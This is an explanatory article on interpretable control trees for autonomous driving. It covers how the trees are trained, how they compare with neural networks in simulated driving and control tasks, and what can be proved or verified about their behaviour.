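# Rohan Paleja and Matthew Gombolay on interpretable control trees for autonomous driving

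## How an interpretable control tree works and how it is trained

A self-driving car needs a policy, a rule its controller uses to turn observations into actions such as a steering angle or an acceleration. Reinforcement learning is one way to get a policy. A program drives a simulated car, receives a reward at each moment for driving well, and adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the return, the total reward in one run. Researchers have trained capable driving policies this way, but almost all are deep neural networks. Such a network computes each action through tens of thousands of multiplications and additions, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside it what the car will do when the vehicle ahead brakes.

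In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) proposed the Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT), a small decision tree whose branches end in short linear formulas for the action. They train it directly with reinforcement learning. "Continuous" means that the action is a number on a scale, such as a steering angle, rather than a choice from a short list. They claim that such trees match or beat neural networks at driving tasks, and that learned controllers must be readable before anyone puts them on the road.

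The work comes from Matthew Gombolay's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Gombolay earned a doctorate at MIT in 2017 and then worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, according to Georgia Tech's *Matthew Gombolay* page. Gombolay supervised Paleja's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), which has a chapter on the trees. Paleja later moved to Lincoln Laboratory and, in autumn 2025, to Purdue University, whose *Rohan Paleja* page lists a robotics laboratory under Paleja's direction. Ford, the US National Science Foundation and Lincoln Laboratory funded the research. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the longer follow-up, has thirteen authors, including four Ford employees.

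A decision tree sends each case through a series of decision nodes. Each node compares one input with a threshold and sends the case left if the input is larger and right if it is not. The case ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. Such a tree is interpretable as Paleja and Niu's team use the term, meaning that a person can understand it from its own structure and parameters, without a second method to explain it afterwards.

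Trees with hard forks are difficult to train by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks. Gradient descent computes how the score would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the better direction. If a hard fork's threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.51, almost every case still goes the same way, so the slope is zero, and for the few cases in between the output jumps. Reinforcement learning makes training harder still, because the situations the car meets change as the policy improves. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier researchers refitted the whole tree from scratch on each new batch of data, which is slow and may never settle.

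Distillation avoids the problem by training a neural network first and then fitting a tree to copy its decisions. The tree only approximates the network, and it tends to be large if the approximation is close. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, point out that VIPER, a prominent distillation algorithm, produces trees of 1,000 nodes. Few people would read a tree of that size, although a computer can check it.

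### Soft trees, and what hardening does to them

Gombolay's group had an earlier answer, the differentiable decision tree. Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko had described one in 1999 for learning from fixed data, and Silva and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning. It has the outline of a decision tree, but each node gives a probability where an ordinary node gives a yes or a no:

y = σ(α(w·x − b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

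Here x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight for each input, b is the threshold, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number α sets how steep the curve is, and the result y is the probability of "true", the left branch. Because the curve is smooth, y has a slope with respect to every parameter, so gradient descent can adjust them all.

The output then mixes all the leaves. In a tree with four leaves L₁ to L₄, where y₁ is the top node and y₂ and y₃ are the nodes below it on the left and right, it is

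L₁·y₁y₂ + L₂·y₁(1 − y₂) + L₃·(1 − y₁)y₃ + L₄·(1 − y₁)(1 − y₃).

Every node applies weights to every input, and every leaf contributes to every action, so a person cannot follow a single branch to see why the car braked.

The group at first made the soft tree readable by converting it after training. At each node they kept only the input with the largest weight and made the sigmoid infinitely steep, which turned it into a yes-or-no test. Both changes alter the policy. Suppose a node has weights (2, 1), threshold 1 and α = 1, and receives the inputs (0, 3). The soft node computes 2·0 + 1·3 − 1 = 2 and goes left with probability σ(2), about 0.88. The converted node uses only the first input, computes 2·0 − 1 = −1, and goes right. Steepening the sigmoid also does harm when a soft node gives equal probability to a leaf that steers left and a leaf that steers equally far right. The soft tree averages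 the two and drives straight, while the hard tree has to swerve one way or the other.

The tree that people read therefore differs from the policy that reinforcement learning trained. How much performance is lost depends on the task. Silva and colleagues hardened trees for problems with a few discrete actions, and the hardened trees still earned up to seven times the reward of a tree fitted in batches. But in continuous control, Paleja and colleagues found that converted trees scored well below their soft originals on all six of their tasks. Marton and colleagues, who had no part in the ICCT project, also saw severe losses on a pendulum task, both from hardening soft trees and from distilling networks.

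### From inputs to an action

An ICCT does the hardening inside the policy, both at every training step and in use, through a process called differentiable crispification. The tree starts out symmetric, with n leaves and n − 1 decision nodes, so a 16-leaf tree has 15 decision nodes and makes four decisions for each action. Each node has the same parameters as a soft node (a weight for every input, a threshold and a steepness), but the calculation is different.

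The worked example in the 2022 paper has a single node with inputs (2, 3), weights (2, 1), threshold 1 and steepness 1. A soft node would use both inputs to compute 2·2 + 1·3 − 1 = 6, and σ(6) is about 0.998. The ICCT first finds the weight with the largest absolute value, here the 2, and marks its position with the vector (1, 0). Multiplying the weights by this vector sets the second weight to zero. The node then computes 2·2 − 1 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95.

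That is still a probability. Next the program sets the number 3 beside a 0 and turns the pair into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the sum. The result is (0.95, 0.05). The program then replaces the larger entry with 1 and the smaller with 0, and the case goes left. Any positive number would have led to the same decision, so the node reduces to 2x₁ − 1 > 0, which means a case goes left if its first input is above 0.5. The second input no longer affects the decision. If the weight were negative, the inequality would point the other way.

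Once the case reaches a leaf, a leaf controller produces the action. An ICCT leaf holds a linear formula rather than a fixed number, because a 16-leaf tree with fixed numbers could output only 16 different steering angles. For each action, the leaf stores a coefficient β and a constant φ for every input, together with a separate set of selector weights. The program keeps the e inputs with the largest selector weights and adds up βx + φ over those inputs. The designer fixes e in advance. With e = 2 the result is a 2-feature ICCT, with all inputs it is a complete ICCT, and with e = 0 the leaf holds a fixed number. Limiting the number of inputs keeps the formula short enough to read easily. A formula over the positions and speeds of 22 vehicles would be no easier to understand than a small network.

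Paleja and colleagues print one trained tree in full. It is a 1-feature ICCT with eight leaves for Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a policy fires a main engine and side engines to set a craft down on a pad. The policy receives eight inputs: two for position, two for velocity, the craft's angle, its angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. The craft falls under the leftmost branch when its left leg is off the ground, its horizontal velocity exceeds −0.07 m/s and its angular velocity is positive. The leaf at the end of that branch sets

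main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

A reader can work out the engine commands directly from this branch. When the craft is upright (angle 0), the main engine receives 0.2 and the side engines −0.5. The side thrust changes sign at an angle of about 0.05, and it responds to tilt almost five times as strongly as the main engine does. An engineer can replace the −0.07 threshold by typing in another number. Training produced that value, and a reader can't tell from the branch why it is a good place to divide the cases, so they have to judge it by how the lander behaves.

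### Training through hard choices

Picking the largest weight and rounding a probability to 0 or 1 are both operations with no useful slope, the same obstacle that keeps ordinary trees out of gradient descent. The ICCT gets around it with the straight-through trick, which uses the hard value when the program computes the action and the soft value's slope when it computes the update. The clearest account is in the 2023 paper, where Paleja and colleagues write it as one line:

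h = h_hard + h_soft − stop_grad(h_soft)

In the example, h_soft is (0.95, 0.05) and h_hard is (1, 0). The function stop_grad returns its argument unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel and h equals (1, 0), so the tree takes one branch. In the backward pass, h_hard has no slope and the stop_grad term counts as a constant, so only the slope of h_soft remains. For the example node, the slope of the sigmoid at 3 is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045.

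Suppose, for example, that the left leaf steers +0.3 and the right leaf −0.1. The tree's output is y·0.3 + (1 − y)·(−0.1), which is +0.3 because y is 1. The update still treats the output as though raising the threshold b by one unit would lower the steering by 0.4 × 0.045, or 0.018. If less steering would have earned more reward, b rises slightly. After enough of these increases, the case falls on the other side of the threshold and the tree switches to the right leaf.

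The choice of input can change in the same way. Softmax turns the example's weights (2, 1) into (0.73, 0.27), so the second input still receives a gradient even though it has no influence on the current action. During training, its weight can grow larger than the first input's, and the node then tests the second input instead. The authors use a softmax temperature of 1. A temperature near zero would bring the soft values closer to the hard ones, but it would also make the gradients vary wildly and the training unstable.

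This gradient is an approximation. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, trace the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it "clearly a biased estimator", meaning that on average it does not equal the true gradient. They add that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this is not guaranteed for several layers. An ICCT puts one hard choice inside another at every node and then multiplies the outcomes along the branch, so the single-layer guarantee does not cover it. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) proves that the method gives a first-order approximation of the true gradient, comparable to following a curve by its tangent in one step. However, the proof concerns choices that a program samples at random, while an ICCT always takes the largest value,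 so the result applies to ICCTs by analogy at best. The case for using the method here is mostly practical. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which applies it to simulations of discrete random events, also reports effective training despite the bias.

The ICCT's developers also tried the Gumbel-Softmax, a common alternative that adds random noise to the weights before the softmax, but returns fell in every variant they tested. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the Gumbel-Softmax in a tree adapted from the ICCT that handles both discrete and continuous actions. Gombolay's group made its own discrete version with the original straight-through method. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*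 (2024), Paleja, Munje and colleagues replaced the linear formula in each leaf with a short table of probabilities over actions.

The reward enters through soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two models together. The actor is the policy, here the tree. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the tree to minimise the average of

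α_π · log π(a|s) − Q(s, a),

where π(a|s) is the probability density that the policy gives to the action. The Q term pushes the tree towards actions that the critic rates highly. The log term penalises a policy that becomes too certain too early, and α_π sets the balance between the two. To explore, the tree in training draws its action from a bell curve centred on the leaf formula's output, with a spread that each leaf learns. In use it outputs the centre itself. This noise is the one difference left between the policy in training and the policy on the car, a much smaller one than the gap that conversion opened.

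The critic is an ordinary neural network with two layers of 256 units and 65,536 connections between them. It isn't needed after training, so people can read the whole deployed policy, but they can't read the model whose judgements of good and bad driving shaped it. Marton and colleagues made the same choice for their own hard trees, reasoning that only the policy has to be simple. Earlier work by Silva and colleagues gives another reason not to use the tree to estimate value. They analysed a toy problem with four states in which the best threshold was 2.5. When a soft tree had to predict future reward, training could settle at five thresholds, only one of them correct, whereas a tree that represented the policy could settle only at about 2.47.

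Trees are still less stable to train than networks. Marton and colleagues observe that a change to the top node can reroute a large share of all cases at once. To stabilize training, they gradually increase the number of steps the policy takes between updates. The designer of an ICCT must also choose the number of leaves before training. The 2022 paper only sketches a procedure for adding levels during training. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026), which builds on this line of work, restructures the tree during training to keep it compact. Some researchers still use soft training. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) keeps the soft nodes and adds a penalty that pushes each node's weight onto a few inputs.

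### Counting the parameters

The authors measure a policy's complexity by the number of parameters it still uses after training. For an ICCT with n leaves, e inputs per leaf formula and d action dimensions, the count is

3(n − 1) + (2e + 1)dn.

Each decision node has three numbers, and each leaf has 2e + 1 numbers per action, where e is the number of inputs in each leaf's formula. The largest 2-feature tree in the 2022 paper has 16 leaves and controls acceleration and lane changes on a simulated multi-lane ring road. Its 15 decision nodes have 3 × 15 = 45 numbers and its leaves have 5 × 2 × 16 = 160, for a total of 205, which matches the published figure. The Lunar Lander tree has eight leaves, one input per formula and two actions, for a total of 21 + 48 = 69.

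The parameter count excludes weights that the tree used only during training. On the ring road, the policy receives the position, speed and lane of 22 vehicles, or 66 inputs, so the 15 nodes have 990 weights during training and keep 15 afterwards. But most of the reduction in parameters comes from the short leaf formulas. A complete ICCT with the same 16 leaves uses all 66 inputs in every formula and has 2,189 parameters. To work out one action by hand with the 2-feature tree, a person makes four comparisons and then evaluates two formulas with two inputs each.

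## Whether small trees drive as well as neural networks in simulation

A tree with 205 parameters is easy to read, but it also needs to drive well. Paleja and colleagues tested their trees on six simulated tasks, four of which involve driving. The other two are Lunar Lander and the inverted pendulum, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. In lane keeping, the policy steers one car along a curving lane for up to 500 steps. Each step earns up to one point, and less as the car drifts from the centre. The other three driving tasks come from Flow, a toolkit for reinforcement learning in traffic. The policy controls one car among simulated human drivers, who accelerate and brake with some random noise. It shares a single-lane ring road with 21 of them, a multi-lane ring with 21, and a figure-8 track with 13.

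All three traffic tasks reward steady flow. At each step the reward depends on how close the average speed of all the vehicles is to a target the designer sets, and the run ends early if two vehicles collide. A policy can score well by smoothing the stop-and-go waves that human drivers create. The return barely measures other parts of driving, such as finding a route or yielding to a pedestrian.

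No policy in the experiment uses a camera. The lane-keeping policy receives 12 numbers, including the car's lateral position, heading and rate of turn. In the traffic tasks, the policy receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle, even those on the far side of the ring. A real car has to estimate these quantities from its sensors, with errors, and can do so only for the vehicles it detects.

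The team trained each policy five times with different random seeds and compared the trees with three plain neural networks. The large network has two layers of 256 units, a common size in this research, and between 67,000 and 84,000 parameters. The medium network has roughly as many parameters as an ICCT uses during training, and the small one has roughly as many as an ICCT keeps afterwards. The team also distilled the large network into ordinary decision trees with a fixed number in each leaf. The better of the two distillation methods, DAgger, lets the tree drive, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and refits the tree to everything recorded so far.

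| Task | 2-feature ICCT | Complete ICCT | Large network | Best network | Tree distilled with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 (all sizes) | 776.6 |
| Lunar Lander | 258.4 | 300.5 | 298.5 | 298.5 (large) | 184.7 |
| Lane keeping | 458.5 | 476.6 | 478.2 | 478.2 (large) | 395.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.7 | 121.8 (small and medium) | 121.5 |
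| Multi-lane ring | 1280.4 | 1248.6 | 1011.9 | 1239.5 (medium) | 1249.4 |
| Figure-8 | 1088.6 | 994.1 | 1104.3 | 1104.3 (large) | 1113.8 |

The scores are average returns, and higher is better. The trees and the networks score about the same on the pendulum and the single-lane ring. On the pendulum, all the networks and all the ICCTs with formulas in their leaves reach the maximum of 1,000. On the single-lane ring, every ICCT and every network scores between 120.5 and 121.9. The top score there, 123.2, comes from a tree that the team distilled without DAgger.

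Lane keeping is a more useful test. The complete ICCT and the large network differ by 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of either. The 2-feature ICCT, which is easier to read, scores about 4% below the large network.

On figure-8, the distilled tree, which has only 46 parameters, scores higher than both the 2-feature ICCT and the large network it copied. The margins are small, and the 2-feature ICCT has a standard error of 21.6, so the order of the three could easily change with other seeds. Still, the result gives no reason to train a tree directly for this task if a network is already available to copy. The complete ICCT scores about 10% below the large network. Distillation falls behind elsewhere, most clearly in lane keeping and on the two non-driving tasks.

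### Where the 33% comes from

In their abstract, Paleja and colleagues write that ICCTs match the baselines or outperform them by up to 33% in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. Both figures come from the multi-lane ring, but from different comparisons.

The small, medium and large networks score 646.4, 1239.5 and 1011.9 on that task, an average of 965.9. The 2-feature ICCT scores 1280.4, which is 33% above the average, 27% above the large network and only about 3% above the medium network, the best of the three. The small network lowers the average most. It has only three units in each layer, so it must reduce all 66 inputs to three numbers before it can choose an action.

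The size ratio refers only to the large network, which has 83,458 parameters on this task. The ICCTs with one, two and three inputs per leaf formula have 141, 205 and 269 parameters, so the large network is 592, 407 and 310 times their size. The medium network has 3,266 parameters, about 16 times as many as the ICCT with two inputs per formula. The best tree therefore has about 3% higher return than the best network and is about one-sixteenth its size.

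The 27% lead over the large network is also shaky, because that network's standard error is 141. Three runs near 1,240 and two near 670 would produce almost exactly the published average and error. If that is roughly what happened, the large network can do about as well as the medium one but sometimes fails to learn the task. The trees' advantage would then be that they train more reliably, as their standard errors on the ring are all below 11. Five runs are too few to say how often the large network fails.

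The 3% lead over the medium network looks more solid because the gap is 41 points and the standard errors are 7.3 and 4.2. Even an ICCT with a fixed number in each leaf and only 77 parameters scores 1271.7, above all three networks. On this task the trees do well with few parameters, and the leaf formulas add almost nothing to the score.

### What readability costs

The effect of shorter formulas varies from task to task. In Lunar Lander, where a score above 200 counts as a successful landing, eight-leaf ICCTs score 190.1 with one input per formula, 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. The tree that the authors print in full to show how readable an ICCT can be has one input per formula, and such trees average slightly below 200. Adding leaves helps less than adding inputs. With two inputs per formula, going from 2 leaves to 32 raised the score only slightly.

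The traffic tasks show a different pattern. On figure-8, the return rises from 1003.8 with fixed numbers in the leaves to 1088.6 with two inputs per formula, then falls to 994.1 when each formula uses all 28 inputs. The complete ICCT is also the weakest ICCT on the multi-lane ring. This is probably because most of the inputs describe distant vehicles that matter little for the next action, and including them all creates more chances for error. In such tasks, a designer may not have to give up any performance to keep formulas short.

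Converting a soft tree to a hard one after training greatly reduces its return. In lane keeping, the return of the soft tree with fixed-number leaves fell from 464.7 to −43,526. Over 500 steps that is about −87 per step, which suggests that the car left its lane and kept going. The return dropped from 1,000 to 5 on the pendulum and from 1033.2 to 322.9 on figure-8. An ICCT needs no such conversion. Training the 2-feature ICCT with the Gumbel-Softmax also reduced its lane-keeping return, from 458.5 to −560.6.

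### Robots and two highways

Paleja and colleagues also ran an ICCT on a physical robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers can remotely control a swarm of small wheeled robots. The tree drove one of 14 robots around a figure-8 track while a screen highlighted the branch it was following. They did not run a neural network for comparison or publish scores, so the run shows only that the tree works on hardware and that an observer can follow its choices live.

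The 2023 paper uses a task closer to ordinary driving. Paleja and colleagues modelled a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, between exits 190 and 192, in the traffic simulator SUMO. The car has to join from the first ramp and leave by the last one, as fast as it safely can. The policy controls acceleration and steering. It receives 19 numbers: the car's own position, speed and lane, plus the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each of four lanes. The reward favours speed and penalises lost time, small gaps, a missed exit, emergency braking and unsafe lane changes.

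The team tested each trained policy in ten episodes. The lane-change figures below are totals for all ten.

| Policy | Parameters | Average return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, 2 leaves, 1 feature | 15 | 878.7 | 14 |
| ICCT, 2 leaves, 2 features | 23 | 899.7 | 7 |
| ICCT, 4 leaves, 1 feature | 33 | 858.6 | 30 |
| ICCT, 4 leaves, 2 features | 49 | 910.9 | 0 |
| ICCT, 8 leaves, 1 feature | 69 | 871.8 | 9 |
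| Small network | 46 | 907.1 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901.3 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897.1 | 3 |

An unsafe lane change is an attempt to merge with too little room ahead or behind, or to move into a lane that does not exist. The 4-leaf, 2-feature ICCT made no unsafe lane changes and earned the highest return. The medium network also made none, but it has almost 18 times as many parameters. The other four trees made between 7 and 30.

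SUMO prevents vehicles from hitting each other by braking them as hard as necessary. The team therefore counted any deceleration above 10 m/s² as a collision, and anything between 5 and 10 m/s² as a hard brake. A car on dry road can brake at about 10 m/s² at most. By this count, the large network had one collision and two hard brakes, and the other policies had neither. The team suspects that the large network overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of its training runs.

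The best tree made no unsafe lane changes in ten trips, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it is safe. A policy that made an unsafe lane change on one trip in four would still complete ten trips without one about 6% of the time. The best tree was also one of five tested, and an engineer could not have predicted from their sizes which would be safe. The 8-leaf tree is larger than the best one and made nine unsafe changes. Return is not a reliable guide to safety either, since the small network had the second-highest return but made 13 unsafe lane changes.

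The second highway is Interstate 280 near Palo Alto in California, where lanes split, appear and end along the route. The full simulation contains 119,347 passenger vehicles and ran very slowly, so the team thinned the traffic and kept vehicles near the controlled car. They compared six ICCTs with the three networks, again in ten episodes each. Two of the 2-feature trees, with two and eight leaves, earned clearly higher returns than any network, and 2-feature trees did better than 1-feature ones. These results support the claim that small trees can cope with a more complicated road, but they add little about safety because the team reported only a chart of returns, with no counts of hard braking or unsafe lane changes.

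### Later comparisons and rival trees

Paleja's group has since found a task on which the trees do worse than networks. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (October 2026), Hirota, Sane and Paleja compare complete ICCTs with networks on lane keeping, the inverted pendulum, Lunar Lander and a harder Lunar Lander with wind, turbulence and random errors in the engine commands. They use three seeds and a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the 2022 study. The ICCTs roughly match a small network on the first three tasks, scoring 193.7 against 185.3 in lane keeping (on a different scale from the 2022 scores), 1,000 against 1,000 on the pendulum and 287.8 against 293.8 in Lunar Lander. On the harder Lunar Lander, the ICCT scores 247.5, about 9% below the small network's 272.1.

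Hirota and colleagues also combined distillation with reinforcement learning by copying a trained network into a tree with linear formulas in its leaves, converting that tree into an ICCT, and training it further. On the harder Lunar Lander, the distilled tree alone scores 125.1. Further training raises the score to 258.7, above the 247.5 of the ICCT trained from scratch. The combination also scores slightly higher in lane keeping and ordinary Lunar Lander. Here, distillation seems more useful as a starting point than as a substitute for direct training.

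The main aim of that study is to have a tree output ten actions at a time, the current one and the next nine, so that a person can see its plan. Trees that learned this from scratch scored poorly on the harder Lunar Lander, with one version falling to 160.8. Those that started from a distilled tree reached 258.4 and 246.2, 12 to 27 points short of the corresponding networks. The authors suspect, but did not test, that the linear leaf formulas cause the remaining gap, and they propose looking for curved formulas that people can still read.

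*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026), by a group in Singapore, compares ICCTs with networks independently of Paleja and Gombolay. The group trained five policies per method and ran each for 100 episodes, using networks with about as many parameters as their trees. In continuous Lunar Lander, the ICCT scored 255.6, 7% below the network's 276.1. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot walks across rough ground, it scored 301.3, 4% below the network's 315.3. The ICCT's Lunar Lander score is close to the 258.4 that Paleja's team published for a 2-feature ICCT, but well below the 300.5 of their complete ICCT.

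Panda and colleagues also ran ICCTs on four tasks in which the policy picks from a list of actions. The ICCT came close to the network on three but failed on the fourth, a version of Lunar Lander, where it scored −85 and the network scored 245. That failure is weaker evidence about driving, because the original ICCT was made for continuous actions such as steering. None of their six tasks involves a car.

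Their own trees did better than both, scoring 282.5 in continuous Lunar Lander and 325.4 on Bipedal Walker. These trees are "oblique", meaning each decision node compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. They also avoid the straight-through trick. Early in training, the output blends the four most promising leaves, and the number gradually falls to one. Panda and colleagues blame the ICCT's lower scores on the trick's approximate gradients, but this seems to be only part of the reason, because the same oblique trees trained with a single use of the trick scored 277.2 and 315.0, only about 5 and 10 points lower. Much of the remaining difference may come from the richer tests at the nodes, which are also harder for a person to read. However, an ICCT applies the trick at every node rather than once, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

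*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* reports that, in representative runs, its penalised soft trees succeeded every time at balancing a pole and at a small version of Pac-Man. The paper used only two seeds per task and did not test driving or compare the trees with ICCTs, so the results are too preliminary to rank the method.

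Other researchers still distil first and simplify afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copy trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method removes the least-visited nodes, runs the policy again, and restores any node whose removal lowers the return too much. Copying works well for simple tasks, but the trees score much lower than the networks on harder ones. On Walker2d, another simulated walking robot, the network scores 3,917 and the tree 1,815 before any pruning. In continuous Lunar Lander, the network scores 262, the full tree about 236, and a 32-leaf version about 206. The eight-leaf, 2-feature ICCT of 2022 scored 258.4 on the same kind of task, although the two teams used different networks and training runs.

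## What can be proved about a tree's behaviour

Simulated runs test a policy only in the situations that come up, while a proof can cover every input in a range. In their 2023 paper, Paleja and colleagues offer two proofs about ICCTs, one about which policies the trees can represent and one about how fast a computer can check what a finished tree will do.

The first result is a universal-approximation theorem. For any continuous rule that turns a bounded range of inputs into an action, and any tolerance, however small, some ICCT stays within that tolerance of the rule across that range. So if a tree scores below a network, the cause is the tree's size or training, not a limit of trees in general.

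The printed proof has a gap. It writes the tree's output as a sum over the leaves, with each leaf's value multiplied by the yes-or-no results along its branch. It then rewrites those products as a plain sum of single tests to apply a 1989 theorem by George Cybenko about neural networks. That second step fails in general. Suppose a tree outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For any sum of one-input tests, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For this tree the totals are 1 and 0, so it can't be written as such a sum.

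The conclusion is still true, for a simpler reason. A continuous function hardly changes inside a small enough box, so a tree can approximate it by cutting the input space into small boxes and giving each one a fixed action. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into ten parts makes 100 boxes for two inputs and a trillion for the 12 inputs of the lane-keeping task. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a tree with 16 leaves, and the case for small trees rests on the simulations.

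### Checking a single decision

The second proof concerns robustness verification, which means proving that the output stays within stated limits for a whole range of inputs. For example, Paleja and colleagues say an engineer might want to check that the car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² if a person is within 5 metres. Their method builds on *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who showed how to check a single tree with a fixed answer in each leaf.

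The method works because each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. At the root the box is unlimited. Each decision node tests one input and splits the box in two along that input, with one piece for each branch. Once the computer has processed the whole tree, it has one box per leaf, and every possible combination of inputs falls in exactly one box. It then takes the part of each box that the rule applies to and checks what the leaf outputs there.

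The linear formula in an ICCT leaf takes its largest and smallest values at corners of the box, and a computer can find them without trying every corner. For the largest value, it uses the upper end of each input's interval if the coefficient is positive and the lower end if it is negative. The total work is proportional to the number of nodes n times the number of inputs d, written O(nd). For the 16-leaf ring-road tree with 66 inputs, the computer goes through about a thousand intervals.

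Suppose, for example, that a tree has one decision node, which asks whether the car's speed v is above 3 m/s. With g as the gap to the person in metres, its two leaves set the acceleration a as follows:

if v > 3: a = 0.4g − 1
otherwise: a = 6 − 0.3v

The rule applies to gaps from 0 to 5 metres. In the first leaf the coefficient of g is positive, so the acceleration peaks at g = 5, where it is 1 m/s², and the leaf passes. In the second leaf the coefficient of v is negative, so the acceleration peaks at v = 0, where it is 6 m/s², and the leaf fails. The acceleration is still 5.1 m/s² at 3 m/s, the highest speed the leaf covers, so the leaf breaks the rule at every speed in its range. An engineer can see which number is responsible and lower the 6 to 5. They can also see that the formula doesn't include the gap, which is a worse problem, and add a decision node that tests it.

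The same boxes can be used to find the smallest input error that would make the output unacceptable. At a speed of 4 m/s and a gap of 3 metres, the original tree accelerates gently, at 0.2 m/s². To reach the failing leaf, the measured speed would have to drop by 1 m/s, but the gap would not have to change. For each failing leaf, Chen and colleagues take the largest change needed in any one input, and then they take the smallest of these values across all the failing leaves. Here the result is 1, so a speed sensor that reads 1 m/s too low is enough to trigger hard acceleration.

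Paleja and colleagues print a formula that takes the smallest change over the inputs, but entering a box requires the largest. In the example, their formula would give 0 because the gap is already inside the failing leaf's range. This slip makes trees look less robust than they are. It does not affect the running time, since both versions go through the same numbers once. In an ICCT, a leaf's formula can also exceed the limit without the input moving to another leaf, so the computer has to check all inputs within a given distance and then search for the largest distance that passes.

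Fast verification depends on having a single tree with hard tests that each use one input. A soft tree blends all its leaves, so it has no boxes to check. For a group of trees that vote, such as a random forest, the same problem is NP-complete.

### Are small networks really harder to check?

Paleja and colleagues also describe verifying neural networks as NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but every known method of finding one, or of ruling one out, takes exponential time in the worst case.

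Many neural networks are made of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula, as easy to check as a leaf. But N units can be on or off in up to 2ᴺ combinations. The large network in the ICCT study has 512 units, which allows too many combinations to list. The small network on the multi-lane ring has six units and at most 64 combinations, so a computer can try them all.

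Modern verifiers rarely need the full list. The tool α,β-CROWN calculates upper and lower bounds on each unit's output and carries them forward through the network. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for instance with one unit on and then off, and tries again. It came first in the 2026 edition of an annual contest for such tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Eleven teams entered, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The test problems include a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway and an image classifier with 138 million parameters,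 over 1,600 times as many as the largest network in the ICCT study. Tools run out of time on some problems, so the classifier's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that they can verify it in general.

Results for controllers are more informative. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a sister contest in which tools must prove how a network and the machine it controls behave over several seconds, which is much harder than checking one decision. One problem uses a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tool must prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, for every starting position and speed in a given range. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, did this in about 3 seconds.

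CORA stopped without an answer after 95 seconds on a spacecraft-docking problem in which the network has two layers of 256 units, the same shape as the large network in the ICCT study. Size only partly explains this, because CORA needed just 8 seconds for a network with a single layer of 500 units that steers a simple vehicle. Training also affects how long verification takes. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the usual way and 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

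Current tools could probably check the 5-metre rule easily on the small and medium networks in the ICCT study. The complexity argument is correct about worst cases, but the practical difference at this size is smaller than it implies. With a tree, the check is guaranteed to be fast, whatever the training produced. If the check fails, an engineer can also trace the failure to a short formula and edit it, whereas a failed check on a network yields an input that causes the failure but no single number to change.

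### From one decision to a whole drive

A tree can pass the 5-metre rule and still let the car hit someone. Suppose the engineer lowers the 6 in the invented tree to 5, so both leaves now pass. The car is travelling at 4 m/s and a person is standing still 5 metres ahead. The first leaf speeds the car up while the gap is above 2.5 metres and slows it down once the gap is smaller, with acceleration staying between −1 and 1 m/s² throughout. The two effects cancel exactly, so the car hits the person at 4 m/s.

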